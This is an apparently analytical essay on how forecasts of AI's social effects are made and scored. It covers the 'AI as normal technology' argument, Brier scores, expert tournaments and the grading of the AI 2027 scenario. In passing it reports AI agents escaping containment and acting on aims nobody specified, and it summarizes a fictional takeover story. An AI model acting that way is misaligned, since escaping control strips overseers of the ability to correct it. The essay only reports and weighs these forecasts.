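Narayanan and Kapoor, who had examined the 78 uses of AI in elections, have also made the most developed argument that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, and Narayanan has since compared its scale to that of the Industrial Revolution. They divide its route into society into four stages:

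1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products.
3. People start to use the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organizations, professions and laws change to make full use of them.

They argue that the last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, kept the old belts and shafts, and gained little. Productivity didn't rise until about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. By then owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

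Safety concerns slow the earlier stages too. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

AI can be widely adopted but used for little of people's work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people were about 25% more productive during the hours they used it. At that rate, even using it for every working hour would raise output by only a quarter. The 25% is the figure most likely to be out of date, because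 today's models can do far more than those of 2024.

#### The later updates

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointing models nor a breakthrough should change whether anyone agrees with them, because their argument is about what happens after a model exists. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and thought this more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

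Narayanan's July 2026 talk applied the argument to programmers. He divided their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something they can answer for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a programmer would finish a project in two-thirds of the time and so could produce at most 1.5 times as much. He expects the other two parts to grow, and says the fourth stage has not really started even in software. His team also found that the reliability of AI agents improved by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply.

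He was not predicting that office work would stay as it is. *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of another of his talks, says the possibility that AI might automate most cognitive labour is "worth taking seriously".

#### Where the argument is vulnerable

Narayanan and Kapoor make some of their claims very hard to refute. They call their core thesis "almost tautological", and Narayanan now says that it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. If any sudden change counts as a discontinuity, then no sudden change can count against the thesis. Their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* gives no time frame for the prediction in its title, just as modernization theorists gave none for their expectation that growth would bring democracy.

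*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to the name. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, and few people would call that normal.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further, arguing that the slowness of institutions is evidence about the institutions, not the technology, and that gradual change can still lead to something entirely new. This is a good point about the next fifty years, but on the next ten the essay almost agrees with its opponents. It says they are probably "closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

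The essay also criticizes the claim that AI will not become more intelligent than people working with AI. Under that claim, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Kasparov's similar view of chess failed when human partners stopped adding anything to the computer's play. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed, whereas trained humans are already near the limit of what anyone can do in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test the claim about forecasting by scoring people and AI systems on the same questions. The persuasion experiments of 2025 don't settle the claim about persuasion, because participants gave up nothing by changing their opinions.

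Their largest omission, which they acknowledge, is military AI. If Dafoe is right that rivalry between armed states most often forces societies to change quickly, the forecast of slow change excludes the area where it is most likely to fail.

#### Mathematics as an early test

The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe have done little to shield mathematicians from AI. No regulator approves proofs, no patient dies if one is wrong, and a computer can check many of them. If their argument is right, such a field should change early, and mathematics did. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, on the results that OpenAI published in October: "They have annihilated my field of research."

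This change took months, which is a reason to doubt that every profession will have decades to adapt. But it is weak evidence about hospitals and courts, where the obstacles remain. Mathematicians have also not yet decided what they will do, so nobody can infer from the proofs how many of them universities will employ in 2035. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that asking "what will happen to mathematics" turns mathematicians into spectators, and that they should decide what they want to happen.

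### How AI differs from industry

A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while a factory takes years to build. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, but personal computers had reached only 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that trying a chatbot differs from reorganizing work around it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. A critic of their argument thinks smartphones and social media are better comparisons, and notes that surveys of adults don't count the AI that companies build into their own systems.

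Faster release still matters even if organizations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor first thought the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast was a bias, but they changed their minds. People used to have years to learn about a technology before they could afford it, and now they must decide about each new use immediately. Huntington worried about demands growing faster than institutions, and his worry applies more strongly to AI than it did to radio.

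AI could also act on its own. Lerner only had to ask what villagers would do with a radio, because the radio would do nothing without them. An AI agent can choose steps that nobody specified, and Aaronson counts agents that escaped their containment among the events that sceptics had thought far away. No machines pursued aims during industrialization, so its history offers no evidence about how often AI would do so or how that would end. Forecasts that humans will lose control of AI may be wrong, but the failure of Lerner's forecasts is not evidence that they are.

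#### No earlier society to copy

Rostow could look to Britain as a model and Lerner to the United States, but no country has yet lived with advanced AI for fifty years. Forecasters therefore can't mistake one country's past with AI for the future of the first countries to adopt it. They could make that mistake later, for example if in 2040 they treat California's experience as Kenya's future.

The lack of a model also makes it harder to choose a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster normally takes a base rate. Modernization theorists had some cases, though too few and badly chosen. AI forecasters have to borrow cases from other technologies, and their forecasts depend on which technology they choose. The last column below starts each interval in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

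| Technology | From | To | Years | The same interval for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | The first iPhone, 2007 | Most American adults own a smartphone, 2013 | 6 | 2028 |
| Electricity | Edison's first central station, 1882 | Large productivity gains in American factories, early 1920s | About 40 | About 2062 |
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Its largest boost to British productivity, after 1850 | Over 80 | After 2100 |

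The dates are more than seventy years apart. Part of the gap comes from the milestones, since owning a phone is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that AI belongs with the few inventions that changed what human beings are. Those inventions have no comparable dates, so a forecaster who accepts this view can't get an interval from them.

Some writers rely on imagination to forecast AI's effects. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize "sweeping visions" of how AI will completely transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid such visions, but their forecast that change will take decades relies heavily on a comparison with electricity and is only as good as that comparison.

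### Which lessons carry over

The postwar failures don't support the conclusion that AI will change little. Forecasters expected too much from industry in Zambia and too little from it in South Korea. The history of industrialization also doesn't show that AI's effects will take decades. It provides only one of several intervals that could be used for comparison, and steam engines improved slowly, whereas AI may improve while institutions are still adapting to the previous version.

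Other lessons don't depend on AI resembling industry, including the warnings about cross-sectional comparisons and about inferring social results directly from capabilities. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay suggests that social effects are harder to forecast than the technology, even for someone who gets the technology right. If AI agents begin to pursue their own aims, forecasters will have to predict what those agents do as well as what voters and companies do.

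Optimists, pessimists and sceptics all need to give their forecasts a deadline. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 would look like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They gave a date but didn't say what would count as a different world. They could still choose measures before the year begins, such as the share of adults in work, the hours that programmers and translators are paid for, and the number of hospitals that let AI prescribe without a doctor.

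## How AI societal forecasts are made and scored

Once a forecaster has named a measure and a date, other people can score the forecast. The simplest way is to count hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But a hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, which anyone can get right. Counting hits also ignores how confident the forecaster was.

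### The Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. They score (0.023 − 1)², or 0.955, on that question. The AI experts gave 8.6% and score 0.835,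 only slightly better.

One terrible score can be bad luck. If forecasters give 2.3% to a thousand different events and 23 of them happen, their average score is an excellent 0.022. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists two skills that improve a forecaster's score. Calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. An analyst who gives every country the world's average yearly risk of a coup may be well calibrated but has no resolution, because the forecasts don't distinguish countries at higher risk from the rest.

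### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 82,000 forecasts over almost two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as more of something, less of it or no change. On average, the experts' forecasts were about as accurate as giving each answer equal probability, and less accurate than formulas that extended recent trends. Events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who combined several, which is a reason to doubt forecasts based on a single theory of modernization or of AI.

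Some slow changes are easier to predict than others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 have known answers so far. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert forecast was 0.60 million. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the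 current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend.

Trends are a poor guide over longer periods, because people change their behaviour. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions published by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), quotes a 1983 article on married American women aged 25 to 44. If their labour force participation had kept rising at its 1960 to 1980 pace, it would have matched married men's 97% within fifteen years, but it levelled off far below that.

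The tournament's most accurate short-term forecasters held much the same range of views on the risk of human extinction as the least accurate. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would.

### Benchmarks and public opinion in one survey

The best evidence for directly comparing capability forecasts with societal ones comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on most of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, their forecasts were 20 points too low.

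Forecasters got both questions about AI's wider effects badly wrong. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

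Two questions provide very little evidence, and the errors went in opposite directions, so forecasters can't correct for them by shifting all their forecasts in the same direction. The second result also depends on the choice of measure. Most voters in the November 2026 exit poll opposed new data centers in their communities, but many of them would presumably still have named prices or immigration as the country's most important problem.

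### Expert panels and prediction markets

The institute's newer project includes far more questions about society. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship daily by 2030, up from 6%. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers.

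Most of these forecasts have not come due, but some about capabilities already look too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or help substantially, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. AI met that condition in November 2026 with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported. A 60% forecast therefore scores 0.16 and a 30% forecast scores 0.49. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

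A panel's forecasts also depend on who is on it. In a *Delphi* study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe and two from Africa. Averaging the experts' answers can cancel out individual mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

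In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%, and anyone with a more accurate estimate can profit by trading. Prediction markets work best for events such as elections, which attract many traders and have a result within months. For distant events, the price is misleading. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth only 58 cents today.

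The website Metaculus avoids that problem by combining forecasts from people who don't bet money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023 that compared forecasts of AI benchmarks. The forecasts from Metaculus's crowd and from Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform underestimated progress the most.

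Political scientists have begun to compare forecasting methods on political questions too. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, compared experts' probabilities for six events with those of Metaculus and several AI systems in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It adjusted the experts' figures because the experts had been too pessimistic in the past. Comparisons with AI systems can mislead when the questions are old, because a model may have read the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives this reason for doubting several claims that AI matches superforecasters.

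### *AI 2027* and its grades

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Unlike a list of separate questions, a scenario can show how a technical advance might provoke a government, and how the government's response might change the technology. But readers can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one. If a story has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

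The AI Futures Project included numbers in its AI 2027 scenario so that it could check its work. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast 15 quantities moved with the pace the scenario predicted, and concludes that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of that pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the prediction. The project averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average would have given 75%.

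They also judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. These grades deserve less weight because they were grading their own work and some of the descriptions, such as AI agents that impress people but often fail, were easy to satisfy. The story's bolder social predictions are set later, including a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent count of 53 predictions, found after a year that those about computing power and benchmarks were mostly late, while several about security and government were early. Matches between predictions and events can be loose, as an example from the forecasting company FutureSearch shows. In the *AI 2027* story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence inside the project in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defense secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after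 the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The two events have a similar political logic, but a strict grader would not count the second as fulfilling the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor judged the social predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay mostly wrong, but one of its political predictions came true. According to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the essay predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, though it expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

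### The Oxford instability model

Statistical models make forecasts from past data. Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, published in 2025, looked as far ahead as 2050 for China, India, Sweden and the United States. They reasoned in four steps:

1. Take official projections of the share of people aged 15 to 64, who pay most of the taxes. China's share falls by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, and the other three countries' by no more than about four.
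2. Calculate how much of each government's spending its revenue has covered since 1960.
3. Extend that ratio to 2050 in a straight line from the last three years of data.
4. Judge whether the government could pay for an ageing population.

They forecast that China will face a fiscal crisis, India will probably need higher taxes, and Sweden and the United States will be stable, though American politicians may have to find the will to pay for pensions.

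The population figures are the strongest part, since most of the workers of 2050 have already been born. The budget lines are much weaker. The data run to 2028, but everything after 2021 is a projection, so the three years each line is based on appear to be forecasts too. The lines are almost flat, so China's crisis comes from the fourth step, the researchers' judgement, not from the extrapolation. The researchers also assume no major war, pandemic or financial crisis before 2050, although the world has had all three since 2008.

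The researchers then gave their data to Claude for comparison. It predicted that China's revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of national income and its spending from 35% to 31%. Revenue would cover 74% of spending in both years, so the forecast gives little sign of a new crisis. Claude also predicted that India's working-age share would rise, while the researchers' own figures show a small fall. Where the two sets of forecasts agree, the agreement is weak support for either, because both came from the same data.

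Nobody can score a forecast of "fiscal crisis" without a definition of the term. Zeng and colleagues' dispute with Peter Turchin, who models historical cycles, shows why. In 2010 Turchin predicted that political instability would spike in the United States and Europe around 2020 because too many graduates would compete for too few elite positions. Turchin thinks the spike has happened. Zeng and colleagues agree that populism has grown but deny that it amounts to a crisis. Their own forecast might be scorable if it were that China's revenue will cover less than 60% of its spending for three years in a row before 2050, by the International Monetary Fund's figures.

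Their model also leaves out AI's effect on the economy. If AI makes Chinese workers much more productive, a smaller workforce could pay for more pensioners.

The track records described so far contain very little about AI's effects on society:

| Exercise | Questions on social, political or economic outcomes | Questions on AI capabilities | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's 2005 study | All, but none on AI | None | About equal to chance |
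| 2022 tournament, 38 resolved questions | Some on weapons and energy; AI's social effects not among the listed topics | At least 4 | AI progress underestimated |
| Survey for 2025, 11 questions | 2 | 9, including 4 on OpenAI's own risk ratings | Mostly close on benchmarks, wrong on both effects |
| Murphy and colleagues' panel, first three surveys | Mainly one survey | Mainly two surveys | Mostly not yet due |
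| *AI 2027*, 15 numbers for 2025 | AI companies' revenue and value, none on politics | Most of them, with 7 on computing power | 65% of the predicted pace |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4 | None | Due between 2029 and 2050 |

### Rewriting "AI will strengthen democracy"

The claim that AI will strengthen democracy is as vague as the postwar expectation that growth would do so. To make it resolvable, a forecaster has to settle five things:

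- Index: the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores 167 countries from 0 to 10 every year.
- Countries: all those with a score above 4 and no higher than 8 in the index for 2028. These are mixed regimes and flawed democracies, which have room to move in both directions.
- Condition: widespread use of AI. Researchers split the countries into a high-use and a low-use half by the share of working-age people who use generative AI at the end of 2028. They then pair each high-use country with a low-use one that has a similar income and democracy score.
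- Date: the index for 2033.
- Base rate: the index's world average rose in only two of the ten five-year periods that ended between 2015 and 2024.

This gives two conditional forecasts. Both are void if average use in the high-use group is below 40% at the end of 2028.

Forecast A is that the high-use countries' average score will be higher in 2033 than in 2028. Given the base rate, a reasonable starting probability is about 20%.

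Forecast B is that the high-use countries' average will rise by more, or fall by less, than that of their low-use partners. If AI makes no difference, this has about a 50% chance of happening. Researchers can check this starting probability by following the same pairs from 2017 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. If the high-use countries were already gaining relative to their partners, the starting probability should be higher.

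Suppose a believer gives 40% to A and 75% to B, while a sceptic gives 15% and 50%. If democracy declines everywhere but less in the high-use countries, A fails and B comes true. The believer's average Brier score is then 0.11 and the sceptic's is 0.14, so the believer does slightly better. If A and B both fail, the believer scores 0.36 and the sceptic still scores 0.14.

Forecast B is the better test of AI's influence, because a world recession would hurt both groups. If high-use countries did no better than their partners, that would count against the believer, who could not then argue that five years was too short. Better results in high-use countries would not prove that AI was the cause, since governments that encourage AI may differ in other ways. Forecasters should add a more objective measure than experts' ratings, such as how often rulers lose elections.

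The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a conditional forecast that experts made with this index. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The historical record suggests a much lower figure, since none of the eight has become authoritarian since the index began in 2006, and seven of them are richer than any democracy that collapsed in Przeworski and Limongi's data. The experts must therefore believe that rapid AI progress would change the odds a great deal. Nobody will be able to check the size of that effect, because the institute can score only the forecasts for the pace of AI progress that actually occurs.

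### What a good score can hide

Dates and probabilities make it harder to excuse a failed forecast as merely early, and base rates make forecasters look at cases that don't fit their theory. But a forecaster who always predicts no change can have a good average score and still miss the one unprecedented event that mattered. Suppose an analyst had given a 98% chance, every year from 1954 to 1979, that the Shah would still rule Iran in December. The analyst would have been wrong only in 1979 and right the other 25 times, with an average Brier score of 0.04.

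Forecasts of slow change are also hard to score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters of long-run dangers get feedback slowly and lack good short-term stand-ins for the outcome. If the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear takes 40 years, most of today's forecasters will have retired before anyone can score their forecasts. Shorter-term questions about early signs help only if those signs do lead to the later result.

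Other changes are hard to define. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected people's average rating of their own lives to stay near 5.5 out of 10 until 2040, however fast AI advances. They may well be right, since the 2008 financial crisis and Covid hardly changed that figure. But this also means the figure could stay flat through a large change in how people live. Similarly, 68% of experts expect AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships. Counting daily users of AI companions would not test that, because people who are already lonely may be more likely to use them.

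Forecasters also answer only the questions that organizers think to ask. A 1977 tournament on Iran would probably have included questions about oil revenue, literacy and the Shah's health. An organizer would have needed to know about Khomeini's sermons, which were circulating on cassette in the bazaars, to ask whether a cleric would be running the country two years later.
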